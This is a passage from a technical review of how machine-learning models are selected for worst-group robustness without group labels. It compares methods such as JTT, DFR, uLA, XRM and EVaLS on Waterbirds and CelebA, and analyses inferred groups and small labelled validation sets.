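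| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| LfF | 75.0 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 52.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| ReSample | 70.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

JTT averages only 0.2 points more than ERM, and it scores 9.3 points lower on CelebA. Its lead depends on CheXpert, where repeating the training examples that the first model misclassified probably helps by repeating the rare class. On the other eleven datasets, JTT averages 1.5 points less than ERM.

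DFR has the highest average, but its result on Waterbirds depends heavily on the evenly divided validation set. Without Waterbirds, CRT leads with 65.1, against 64.2 for DFR. Both methods are still well ahead of ERM, so balancing the classes in the final layer is useful to a developer without group labels. But it doesn't replace those labels on CelebA, where DFR reaches 90.4% with group labels and oracle model selection, 16.7 points more than with class labels alone.

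Yang and colleagues also warn against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone, because models that do well on it tend to have low precision on at least one class, meaning that many of the examples they assign to that class don't belong there. On CelebA, with group labels and oracle selection, group DRO has a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (89.0% versus 62.6%), but its precision on its worst class is lower (61.5% versus 76.4%). Worst-class accuracy doesn't measure precision either, so a developer who selects by it can still choose a model that raises many false alarms, which is a serious problem in medical diagnosis.

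### When worst-class accuracy tracks the worst group

Worst-class accuracy can guide model selection only if the worst group belongs to the class with the lower accuracy. Otherwise, a change in that group's accuracy does not change the score. The group must also be large enough, or fail badly enough, to lower its class's accuracy noticeably. If a minority group makes up a share $s$ of its class, a one-point gain on that group raises class accuracy by only $s$ points.

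Both conditions hold in the Waterbirds validation set, and on CivilComments if the groups are the four coarse ones. On CelebA, blond men belong to the weaker class but are too few to change its accuracy much. Worst-class accuracy still works fairly well there, probably because models that do badly on blond people in general also do badly on blond men, so raising the class's accuracy tends to help both blond men and blond women. The 5-point average loss shows that this sometimes fails.

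The worst-class criterion can pick the wrong model when the classes are balanced. Suppose that two classes are equally common, that 95% of each class fits the spurious correlation, and that each model has the same accuracies in both classes.

| Part of each class | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 95% | 99 | 93 |
| Minority group | 5% | 40 | 85 |
| **Worst-class accuracy** | | **96.05** | **92.6** |
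| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **40** | **85** |

Worst-class accuracy selects A, which misclassifies 60% of each minority group. Balanced accuracy and average accuracy are also 96.05 and 92.6, so they make the same mistake. B gains 45 points on the minority group and gives up 6 on the majority, so worst-class accuracy favours it only if

$$45\,s > 6\,(1 - s), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s > \frac{6}{51} \approx 11.8\%.$$

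None of the twelve datasets tests well the combination of equal classes, a strong shortcut and a validation set that resembles the training data. Only Waterbirds has a shortcut nearly as strong as the one in the invented data, where Cramér's V is 0.90, but its validation set removes the correlation. MultiNLI has equal classes and very small minority groups, but its shortcut is weak. Its results do confirm that balanced accuracy offers no advantage when the classes are equal, since selecting by either balanced or average accuracy loses 3.7 points. The low average loss in the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what happens under this combination.

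### Balanced accuracy and margin control

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested selection by balanced accuracy together with a new kind of training loss. If the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ and the model's output is $f(x)$, the margin $y f(x)$ measures how confidently the model gets an example right. Ordinary cross-entropy continues to fall as margins grow, so training can keep raising the margins of majority examples through the shortcut. In a simplified linear task, they prove that the maximum-margin solution can rely more on the shortcut than on the feature that defines the class. They also prove that, with fewer features than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the defining feature.

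Their losses therefore discourage large margins. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared output:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SD}} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda\, f(x)^2.$$

Another, $\sigma$-stitch, behaves like cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then rises again. Puli and colleagues tuned every method on the validation set twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by balanced accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies, averaged over two runs.

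| Method | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by balanced accuracy | CivilComments, by worst group | CivilComments, by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| $\sigma$-stitch | 81.1 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 |

JTT loses 21.9 points on CelebA, close to the 21.7 points it loses in Yang and colleagues' results, and again scores below ERM. On Waterbirds, it scores 71.7% under both selection methods.

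The margin losses degrade less without group labels. Even without them, $\sigma$-stitch does slightly better on CelebA than JTT does with them, although two runs are too few to establish such a small lead. Puli and colleagues report that their losses work well across all the learning rates and penalties they tried, while ERM needs careful tuning. A poor choice of settings therefore does less damage. But the four margin losses they tested still lose between 4.4 and 11.1 points on CelebA without group labels.

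They justify balanced accuracy by arguing that when some feature determines the label perfectly, only a model that relies mainly on that feature can reach the highest validation accuracy. This is true of a perfect model, which gets every group right. But developers usually have to choose between imperfect models, and the equal-class example shows that the one with higher validation accuracy can rely more on the shortcut.

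### The price of selecting without groups

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), returns to average accuracy and measures its cost as a ratio, the "price of unawareness":

$$\mathrm{PoU} = \frac{\text{best worst-group test accuracy among all settings tried}}{\text{worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best average on validation data}}.$$

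A ratio of 1 means that selecting without group labels works as well as selecting with them. To keep group information out of the Waterbirds validation set, its examples were weighted to match the group proportions in the training data. With this weighting, the ratio was 1.36 for JTT, 1.32 for LfF and 1.53 for MaskTune. When models were selected by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 44.5% for JTT and 44.9% for ERM, so JTT no longer had an advantage.

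ERM's ratio was only 1.03, but a ratio can also be low because every setting performed poorly, and ERM's best setting reached only about 46%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that average accuracy can be a poor guide to when to stop training. As their network learned to classify minority examples in Waterbirds, its accuracy on majority examples temporarily fell, which lowered the average. Early stopping based on average accuracy could therefore end training just as worst-group accuracy was improving.

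TAB avoids the selection problem by having no hyperparameters of its own. It records every training example's loss throughout a first training run, splits each class into two clusters by these loss histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. It then trains a new model from scratch. TAB reached 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, compared with 44.9% and 34.8% for ERM. Its price of unawareness is 1 by definition, because there is only one setting to choose. Its accuracy on CelebA is still low compared with the 85.7% reached by group DRO, which trained with group labels.

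MaskTune scored 37.0% on CelebA in the same experiments, far below the 78.0% that its paper reports without group labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and only 15% of the training images, so the gap doesn't disprove the earlier result, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on the training setup.

### Validation loss and recent practice

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) selects every model using only class labels, by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1, a score that combines precision with accuracy on each class. It does not compare this with selection by group labels, so its experiments do not show how much performance is lost by using class labels alone.

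*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) presents a method that estimates how much information about the class remains after removing what the background can imitate, and can add a penalty that preserves this information. In one experiment, selecting the method's coefficient after training increased this information in a subpopulation found by an algorithm, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. The selected coefficient also had the lowest validation loss in every run, so using that loss, which requires class labels but no group labels, would have selected the same one.

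Yang and colleagues found a similar drop on Waterbirds, where stopping training at the lowest validation loss gave a result 12.5 points below their oracle. Stopping by worst-class accuracy lost only 0.8 points on that dataset, so both findings are evidence against selecting models by validation loss, not against using class labels in general.

Mansouri also measured how much high accuracy can depend on the background. Networks trained by ERM correctly classified 92.0% of waterbirds on water. When he pasted the same birds onto other backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2% on water but 40.6% on land. A model that depends on the water can therefore score above 90% on the waterbird class if the validation set contains few waterbirds on land.

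## Choosing models with inferred groups

Class labels do not distinguish waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, so any score that uses only class labels mixes the two. An algorithm can try to divide each class into groups, for example by finding the images that a biased model gets wrong. The developer then selects the model with the highest accuracy on the worst inferred group in the validation set. Two papers apply the same method to image datasets and find that worst-group accuracy differs by less than 3 points between models selected with true groups and those selected with inferred groups. But each algorithm assumes something about which feature is spurious, and the data alone cannot confirm that assumption.

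### A biased classifier in place of group labels

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) proposed unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which uses a deliberately limited classifier as a proxy for the spurious attribute. The developer first trains a network by self-supervised learning, which needs no class labels. The network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. The developer then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier to predict the class labels from its features. A linear classifier has little capacity, so it should learn whichever pattern is easiest to read from the features and misclassify examples that don't fit that pattern.

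Tsirigotis and colleagues tested how accurately linear classifiers could predict the shortcut and the target from the self-supervised features, counting all groups equally. On CelebA, accuracy was 90.6% for gender, the shortcut, and 75.4% for hair colour, the target. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small images of ten kinds of object, and each kind usually comes with its own type of image noise. On that dataset, accuracy was 82.1% for the noise and 36.5% for the object.

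The final model starts from the same self-supervised network. If $\hat y_b(x)$ is the proxy's prediction and $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the model's output for class $y$, training fits

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_b(x))\big),$$

where $\hat p(y \mid \hat y_b)$ estimates how often class $y$ occurs in the training data when the proxy predicts $\hat y_b$. This term already accounts for what the proxy can predict, so the network has to learn the rest. The developer drops the term at test time. With $\eta = 0$, training reduces to ERM.

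The same proxy supplies the validation groups. It divides the validation set into cells, one for each pair of true class $y$ and proxy prediction $b$:

$$S_{y,b} = \{\, i : y_i = y,\; \hat y_b(x_i) = b \,\}.$$

With $K$ classes there are up to $K^2$ cells, and the score of a model $f$ is either the average or the minimum of its accuracies on them:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b} \mathrm{Acc}(f, S_{y,b}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{y,b}\, \mathrm{Acc}(f, S_{y,b}).$$

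Tsirigotis and colleagues use the minimum for Waterbirds and CelebA, which have two classes each, and the average for datasets with more classes. Ten classes give a hundred cells, so the minimum could depend on a few images.

The two invented CelebA checkpoints from earlier show how the cells work. Suppose the validation set has 10,000 images, and the proxy classifies most blond men and 15% of blond women as not blond. Suppose also that each checkpoint's accuracy on a given group is the same in every cell.

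| True class | Proxy's prediction | Women | Men | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Blond | 1,190 | 20 | 87.3 | 90.9 |
| Blond | Not blond | 210 | 70 | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Not blond | Blond | 440 | 10 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Not blond | Not blond | 3,960 | 4,100 | 98.0 | 92.5 |
| **Average of the cells** | | | | **89.9** | **91.2** |
| **Worst cell** | | | | **77.3** | **89.5** |

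Men are 6% of the blond class but 25% of the blond images that the proxy misclassifies, so both scores select B. B's 40-point lead on blond men shrinks to 12 points in this cell because most of its images are still of women, but the ranking is correct. Worst-cell accuracy also selects B in the earlier case where B scores only 85% on blond women and worst-class accuracy selects A. In that case, worst-cell accuracy is 85.0% for B and 77.3% for A.

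### uLA's results

uLA tunes itself with this score. Tsirigotis and colleagues tried 64 random combinations of settings per dataset, or 128 on Waterbirds, and scored the model after every epoch. The settings include how long to train the proxy, so different candidates can have different cells. Their scores are then not strictly comparable, because a proxy that produces easier cells can raise the score without improving the model.

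The table gives worst-group test accuracies from the uLA paper. Logit correction, an earlier method, uses the same kind of adjustment but trains the biased and final networks together.

| Method | Group labels for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (also uses them in training) | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Logit correction | Yes | 90.5 ± 1.1 | 88.1 ± 0.8 |
| JTT | Yes | 86.0 | 81.1 |
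| LfF | Yes | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| uLA | No | 86.1 ± 1.5 | 86.5 ± 3.7 |
| MaskTune | No | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 78.0 ± 1.2 |

Without group labels, uLA matches JTT on Waterbirds and beats it by 5.4 points on CelebA. It is below logit correction, the most similar method tuned with group labels, by 4.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 on CelebA. Its CelebA result has a large standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. The methods also differ in how they train, so the table does not isolate the effect of model selection.

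CelebA is a better test than Waterbirds, whose evenly divided validation set already makes selection easier. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues also used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of training their own self-supervised one.

### A proxy that learns too much

The criterion depends on the proxy misclassifying some validation examples. If the proxy classifies them all correctly, the cells with $y \neq b$ are empty and only one cell per class remains. The average over the cells is then balanced accuracy, and the minimum is worst-class accuracy, so the inferred groups provide no information beyond the class labels.

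Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that a proxy network trained end to end with class labels may fit the whole training set. Their criterion then becomes ordinary accuracy on data like the training data, which is a poor guide to accuracy with all groups counted equally. A linear classifier on self-supervised features usually cannot fit the training set completely.

They tested both kinds of proxy on corrupted CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images contradicting the shortcut, and searched the same range of settings for each. The correlation between each setting's best validation score and the selected model's group-balanced test accuracy was 0.819 with self-supervised features (95% confidence interval 0.721 to 0.885) and 0.690 with supervised training (0.588 to 0.770). The intervals overlap slightly and the comparison covers one artificial dataset, so the advantage of self-supervised features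 is likely but not firmly established.

Methods that use a first model's mistakes, such as JTT, face the same problem unless they stop that model early. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, report that earlier methods of this kind reach 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ideal early stopping and 68% without it.

### XRM: making two networks more biased

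Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, avoids early stopping by making the first stage more biased as training continues. The developer splits the training set into random halves and trains a network on each. Each network also classifies the half that it does not train on. If it predicts a wrong class there with confidence, its prediction may replace the label that the other network learns from. With $C$ classes and a predicted class of probability $p$, the chance of replacement is

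$$\frac{C}{C-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

With two classes, a wrong prediction at 50% confidence never replaces the label, while one at 95% confidence replaces it nine times out of ten. Confident mistakes are more common on minority examples, so the labels of these examples gradually change to match the shortcut, and both networks come to rely on it more.

After training its two networks, XRM divides the examples into two environments, the usual term for parts of the data with their own distributions. An example goes into one environment if either network misclassifies it and into the other if both are right. This rule also works on validation examples, which neither network has seen. Each combination of class and environment is an inferred group, and the developer uses these groups to train and select a final model.

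XRM also needs settings for its two networks, and it chooses those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that each changed label is evidence that the networks rely on the shortcut. But confident mistakes can have other causes, such as wrong class labels. The XRM paper cites CrossSplit, a method that uses almost the same signal to find such labels.

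The next table compares worst-group accuracy with three kinds of groups. With "class labels", each class counts as one group.

| Benchmark | ERM, class labels | ERM, human groups | ERM, XRM groups | Group DRO, class labels | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
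| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| **Average** | **64.0** | **66.9** | **64.7** | **67.7** | **80.5** | **80.4** |

With group DRO, XRM's groups work as well as human annotations, which is a strong result for a procedure that uses no group labels. However, group DRO uses the groups for both training and selection. ERM ignores groups in training, so its three columns show the effect of selection alone. Selecting ERM models with human groups instead of class labels adds only 2.9 points, so better selection could help only a little in these experiments. XRM's groups recover about a quarter of that gain, and on CivilComments they do worse than class labels. XRM's results are therefore much better evidence for using inferred groups in training than in selection.

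XRM's groups can also fail badly. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded data until all inferred groups were equally large, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% for human-annotated groups and 65.4% with class labels used as the groups.

### Selecting one method with true and inferred groups

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, isolate model selection more directly. Their method, environment-based validation and loss-based sampling (EVaLS), starts from a trained ERM network and splits the validation set in half. It retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples in each class from one half, and uses the other half for model selection.

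EVaLS divides the selection half using environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), an algorithm that Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel published in 2021. EIIL uses the ERM network's predictions to look for the division into two environments that most strongly violates the principle that one final rule should be best in every environment. If a shortcut works well in one environment and badly in the other, no single rule based on it can be best in both. EVaLS then splits each environment by class to form the inferred groups, and selects the number of retraining examples and its other settings by accuracy on the worst of these groups.

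EVaLS-GL is the same method with true group labels for selection. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, make a similar comparison for GramClust, which groups images by visual style. For each image, GramClust takes a layer of a network with $C$ channels and $M$ positions, arranges its values in an $M \times C$ matrix $\phi(x)$, and computes the Gram matrix

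$$G(x) = \frac{1}{M}\,\phi(x)^\top \phi(x).$$

A Gram matrix records which channels respond together, regardless of where in the image they respond, so it describes texture and colour better than shape. GramClust clusters the training images by their Gram matrices, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and splits each cluster by class to form groups. It then trains with group DRO on these groups and selects models by worst-group accuracy.

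| Method and dataset | True groups for selection | Inferred groups for selection |
|---|---|---|
| EVaLS, Waterbirds | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 3.1 |
| EVaLS, CelebA | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 85.3 ± 0.4 |
| EVaLS, UrbanCars | 83.5 ± 1.7 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |
| GramClust, Waterbirds | 85.3 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 1.1 |
| GramClust, CelebA | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 80.3 ± 1.9 |

EVaLS gives the clearest evidence that inferred groups can replace true ones in model selection. The largest loss from using inferred groups is 1.4 points, on UrbanCars, a set of car images with more than one spurious attribute. All three differences are within the variation between runs. On CelebA, EVaLS reaches 85.3%, well above the 73.7% that LaBonte and colleagues reached by balancing only the classes. But the choice of model may matter little in EVaLS, since it changes only the final layer, and three runs per dataset are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

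GramClust did better on CelebA with inferred groups than with true groups, but Roburin and colleagues ran a new search for training settings only for the version with inferred groups. For the version with true groups, they reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen with a group-labelled validation set. The comparison therefore shows that the new search found good settings, but not that inferred groups are better than true ones for choosing among the same candidates. GramClust's reported lead of 24.3 points over JTT on CelebA is also inflated, because Roburin and colleagues trained JTT without early stopping, and it reached only 56.0%.

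Ghaznavi and colleagues limit EVaLS to datasets with a strong spurious correlation. They measured how much a minority group's share differs between the two environments that EIIL finds in a class. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with a spurious correlation, but only 0.8 points for the rarer class of CivilComments and between 1 and 2 points for two classes of MultiNLI. They explain the small differences by saying that the attributes barely predict the class and so are only weakly represented in the network's final layers. Environments with nearly the same mix of groups cannot be used to identify which group a model neglects.

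### How well inferred groups rank checkpoints

A selection score should rank models in the same order as true worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) measures this for a neural classification tree. The method trains a network briefly, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch, and repeating the procedure makes the tree deeper.

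The tree's pseudo worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any branch, measured on the validation examples that the network sends there. Every example in a branch has the same predicted class, so the score measures how often that prediction is right in the worst branch. This is closer to precision than to worst-group accuracy, so the pseudo score may not closely match the true one.

The paper computes the rank correlation between pseudo and true worst-group accuracy across training epochs. A value of 1 means both measures rank the checkpoints identically.

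| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 ± 0.08 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.71 ± 0.04 |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

The CelebA result is especially useful because the validation set has the same imbalance as the training set. The method reaches 86.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group labels, close to uLA and EVaLS. However, the correlations only compare epochs within a run, and early epochs may be so poor that almost any score ranks them below later ones, which is easier than choosing between several good settings.

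The task in the last dataset is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and eights are rare in training. The paper attributes the low correlation to a weak shortcut. ERM already reaches 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the first model classifies many eights correctly and sends them to the easy branch.

A formula in the paper shows how the first model's reliance on the shortcut affects its mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that fit the spurious correlation, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share on which the model's prediction departs from the spurious attribute. Minority examples then make up this share of the mistakes:

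$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up about 72% of the mistakes. Their share in JTT's error set on Waterbirds was 46%, so real models depart from this idealized case, but selection doesn't need a set made up only of minority examples. In the earlier invented example with equal classes, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the wrong model unless minority examples made up more than 11.8% of each class. If the developer compares the two models on the first model's mistakes instead, the formula gives a minority share above 11.8% as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 28%. This calculation assumes that each model is equally accurate on a group inside and outside the set of mistakes.

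### Why the data cannot identify the spurious feature

All these methods face a theoretical objection. *ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) shows that no algorithm can learn which features are reliable from a mixture of unlabelled environments unless it has further assumptions or information, because the same data can come from a world in which one feature is spurious or from one in which a different feature is.

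Pezeshki and colleagues give an example with coloured digits. A digit's shape and its colour each agree with a two-valued label in a certain share of the training images. One of the two is reliable and agrees with the label equally often in the test images, while the spurious one agrees in only 10% of them. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, so the training distribution is

$$P(\text{shape}, y, \text{colour}) = P(y)\,P(\text{shape} \mid y)\,P(\text{colour} \mid y).$$

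The formula is the same whichever feature is reliable. The next table gives test accuracy for two pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have indistinguishable training data.

| Agreement with the label in training | Reliable feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
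| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

Colour is easier to learn than shape, so XRM helps when colour is spurious and does harm when colour is reliable. The developer cannot tell from the training images which case applies. Validation images from the same source have the same distribution, so a selection score computed from images and class labels cannot distinguish the two cases either. Group labels can, because an annotator who marks colour has already decided that colour is the spurious attribute.

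In more general terms, Pezeshki and colleagues state the requirement for useful environments $E$ as

$$Y \perp E \mid X_{\mathrm{inv}},$$

which means that once the reliable feature $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is known, the environment gives no further information about the class. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the reliable feature, which is what the developer is trying to find.

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the objection and recommend XRM for problems where the model should ignore the feature it learns fastest. Ghaznavi and colleagues reply that EVaLS makes a trained model less dependent on whatever shortcut it has learned, and does not try to identify spurious attributes from data alone. This narrower task still requires assuming that the feature the model relies on is spurious, when the model may rely on it because it is reliable. If colour is the reliable feature, a model trained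 with ERM should use it, and reducing that reliance makes the model worse.

Each method replaces the missing information with an assumption of its own.

| Method | How it divides each class | What it assumes about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| uLA | By a linear classifier's predictions | It is easier to read from self-supervised features than the class is |
| XRM | By the mistakes of two networks | Networks learn it first and make confident mistakes because of it |
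| EVaLS | By environments inferred from an ERM network | The trained network relies on it, and its outputs reveal this |
| GramClust | By clusters of Gram matrices | It shows in texture, colour or similar visual statistics |
| Neural classification tree | By easy and hard branches | Networks learn it in the first few epochs |

These assumptions are plausible for backgrounds and image noise, and they hold well enough on Waterbirds and CelebA. But one of them fails on the digits with few eights, even though that dataset is simple. A developer who knows the subject may be able to judge whether the easiest feature is likely to be spurious, which takes much less work than labelling a validation set.

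### Design choices made with known groups

A method that runs without group labels may still have been developed with them. Roburin and colleagues compared network layers for GramClust by how well the resulting clusters matched the true backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. The layer they used in their main experiments gave the best match, 93.4%. They also note that EIIL and GEORGE, another clustering method, train their final models with settings that Sagawa and colleagues found using group labels.

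The other methods used group labels less directly. Tsirigotis and colleagues used labels for the spurious attribute to confirm that their self-supervised features still contained it, and to select models when comparing versions of uLA. Pezeshki and colleagues justified counting changed labels partly by showing that the count correlates with true worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In experiments on the neural classification tree's components, the better of two tree depths was chosen by test performance, which was true worst-group accuracy on most of the datasets. For the main results, the depth was chosen by the pseudo score.

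These uses reveal much less about the groups than tuning every run by worst-group accuracy does, because a layer or rule that stays the same across datasets has few ways to adapt to the groups in any one of them. XRM was also tested on five domain generalization datasets, where the human annotations are the actual sources of the images. Average accuracy across the five was 61.1% for ERM, 64.2% for the CORAL method with the true sources, and 62.8% for CORAL with XRM's environments. XRM's environments kept about half of the gain from using the true sources, a smaller share than on the four standard benchmarks.

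EVaLS shows how hard it is to eliminate the need for group labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues excluded CivilComments and MultiNLI because the environments EIIL inferred there had nearly the same mix of groups as each other, and they needed group labels to measure that mix. A developer without group labels cannot check this, and so cannot tell whether a new dataset is more like CelebA, where EVaLS works well, or CivilComments, where its designers advise against using it.

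## How small a labelled validation set can be

Inferring groups avoids annotation but requires an assumption about the shortcut. A developer who already knows the spurious attribute can instead label a few validation examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labelling a tenth of the usual number keeps most of the benefit. With fewer labels, the smallest group shrinks to a handful of examples, and model selection depends increasingly on chance.

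### Tuning JTT on fewer images

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on the full validation set and then on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it. The table adds the approximate number of images in the smallest group, assuming the smaller sets keep the original group proportions.

| Validation set | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Blond men | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
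|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

The original caption says that performance drops on CelebA when the validation set is cut to one twentieth of its size, but the numbers show this drop on Waterbirds. The paper's main text matches the numbers, and says JTT still does well with 119 validation images for Waterbirds (a tenth of the full set) and 993 for CelebA (a twentieth).

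On CelebA, the first three results are identical, so the search probably chose the same model each time. The slightly higher result at one twentieth means very little, because the test set contains only 180 blond men and the difference between 81.1% and 82.2% is two photographs.

The drop on Waterbirds is too large to be noise in the test set, since it amounts to about 70 of the 642 images of waterbirds on land. But it could be due to which 60 validation images happened to remain. Accuracy was lower with a fifth of the validation set than with a tenth, which suggests that the particular images matter.

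Even the smallest sets were much better than no group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning on the smallest group-labelled sets raised it by 13.5 points on Waterbirds, where the set included about seven waterbirds on land, and by 41.6 points on CelebA, where it included about nine blond men.

### The sampling error of a small group

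If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the validation set contains $n$ randomly drawn examples of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points for 133 examples, 9.9 points for 13 and 13.5 points for 7. Cutting the set to a twentieth of its size more than quadruples the standard error. With 7 examples, the measured accuracy can take only eight values, about 14 points apart.

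Comparing two models' accuracy is somewhat easier than measuring either one's, because both are tested on the same examples and tend to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose model B is right and model A is wrong on 10% of a group, A is right and B is wrong on 5%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. B is then 5 percentage points more accurate. With 133 examples, B scores higher about 92% of the time. With 13 examples, B scores higher only 53% of the time, the two tie 28% of the time, and A scores higher 19%.

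A small set can therefore distinguish a model that no longer uses the shortcut from one that still does, but not two models that differ by a few points. This is probably why so few labels were enough for CelebA. The JTT model selected by average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy about 40 points lower than the one selected by worst-group accuracy, and a gap that wide is visible even with only nine blond men in the validation set.

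### Why a large search favours lucky models

A developer usually compares many more than two models, and when scores are noisy, the highest tends to belong to a model that was lucky. Suppose 50 candidates each have 75% accuracy on the worst group, another has 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The developer picks the highest score and breaks ties at random.

| Examples in the group | Chance that at least one of the 50 weaker models scores 100% | Chance of selecting the better model |
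|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 13 | 70% | 9% |
| 133 | Almost zero | About 71% |

A developer picking a model at random would find the better one 2% of the time, so seven examples hardly help here. The validation score is also misleading, because the selected model will almost always score 100% but usually have a true accuracy of 75%.

Real candidates are less independent than this, because two checkpoints from neighbouring epochs make nearly the same mistakes. A thousand checkpoints therefore offer far fewer than a thousand chances of a lucky score, but the size of the search still matters. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and penalty and three values of $T$, and trained for up to 300 epochs, which gives up to 2,700 checkpoints for each value of $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$. On CelebA, they also tried three combinations, but with two values of $T$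 and up to 50 epochs, which gives up to 300. The larger search may be one reason why the smallest Waterbirds validation set led to a poor choice.

A developer with few labels can reduce this risk by trying fewer settings or by scoring only the final checkpoint of each run. Either way, the narrower search may leave out the good settings, as the early results for ERM on CelebA suggest.

### Labels for a fraction of the minority examples

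*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) repeats the test with more methods. Like CVaR DRO, its own method, BR-DRO, gives more weight to examples with high loss. In BR-DRO, however, a second, deliberately simple model assigns the weights from the network's features and the class label. Such a model can pick out examples that share a simple feature, such as the background, but not scattered mislabelled images. One version of BR-DRO keeps the second model simple with an information bottleneck, and the other uses an $\ell_2$ penalty.

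The experiment varied the fraction $p$ of minority validation examples with group labels. The last column gives the paper's main results, obtained by using worst-group accuracy for tuning.

| Dataset and method | No labels | 2% | 5% | 10% | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: JTT | 62.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Waterbirds: CVaR DRO | 63.9 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| Waterbirds: LfF | 48.6 | 58.9 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
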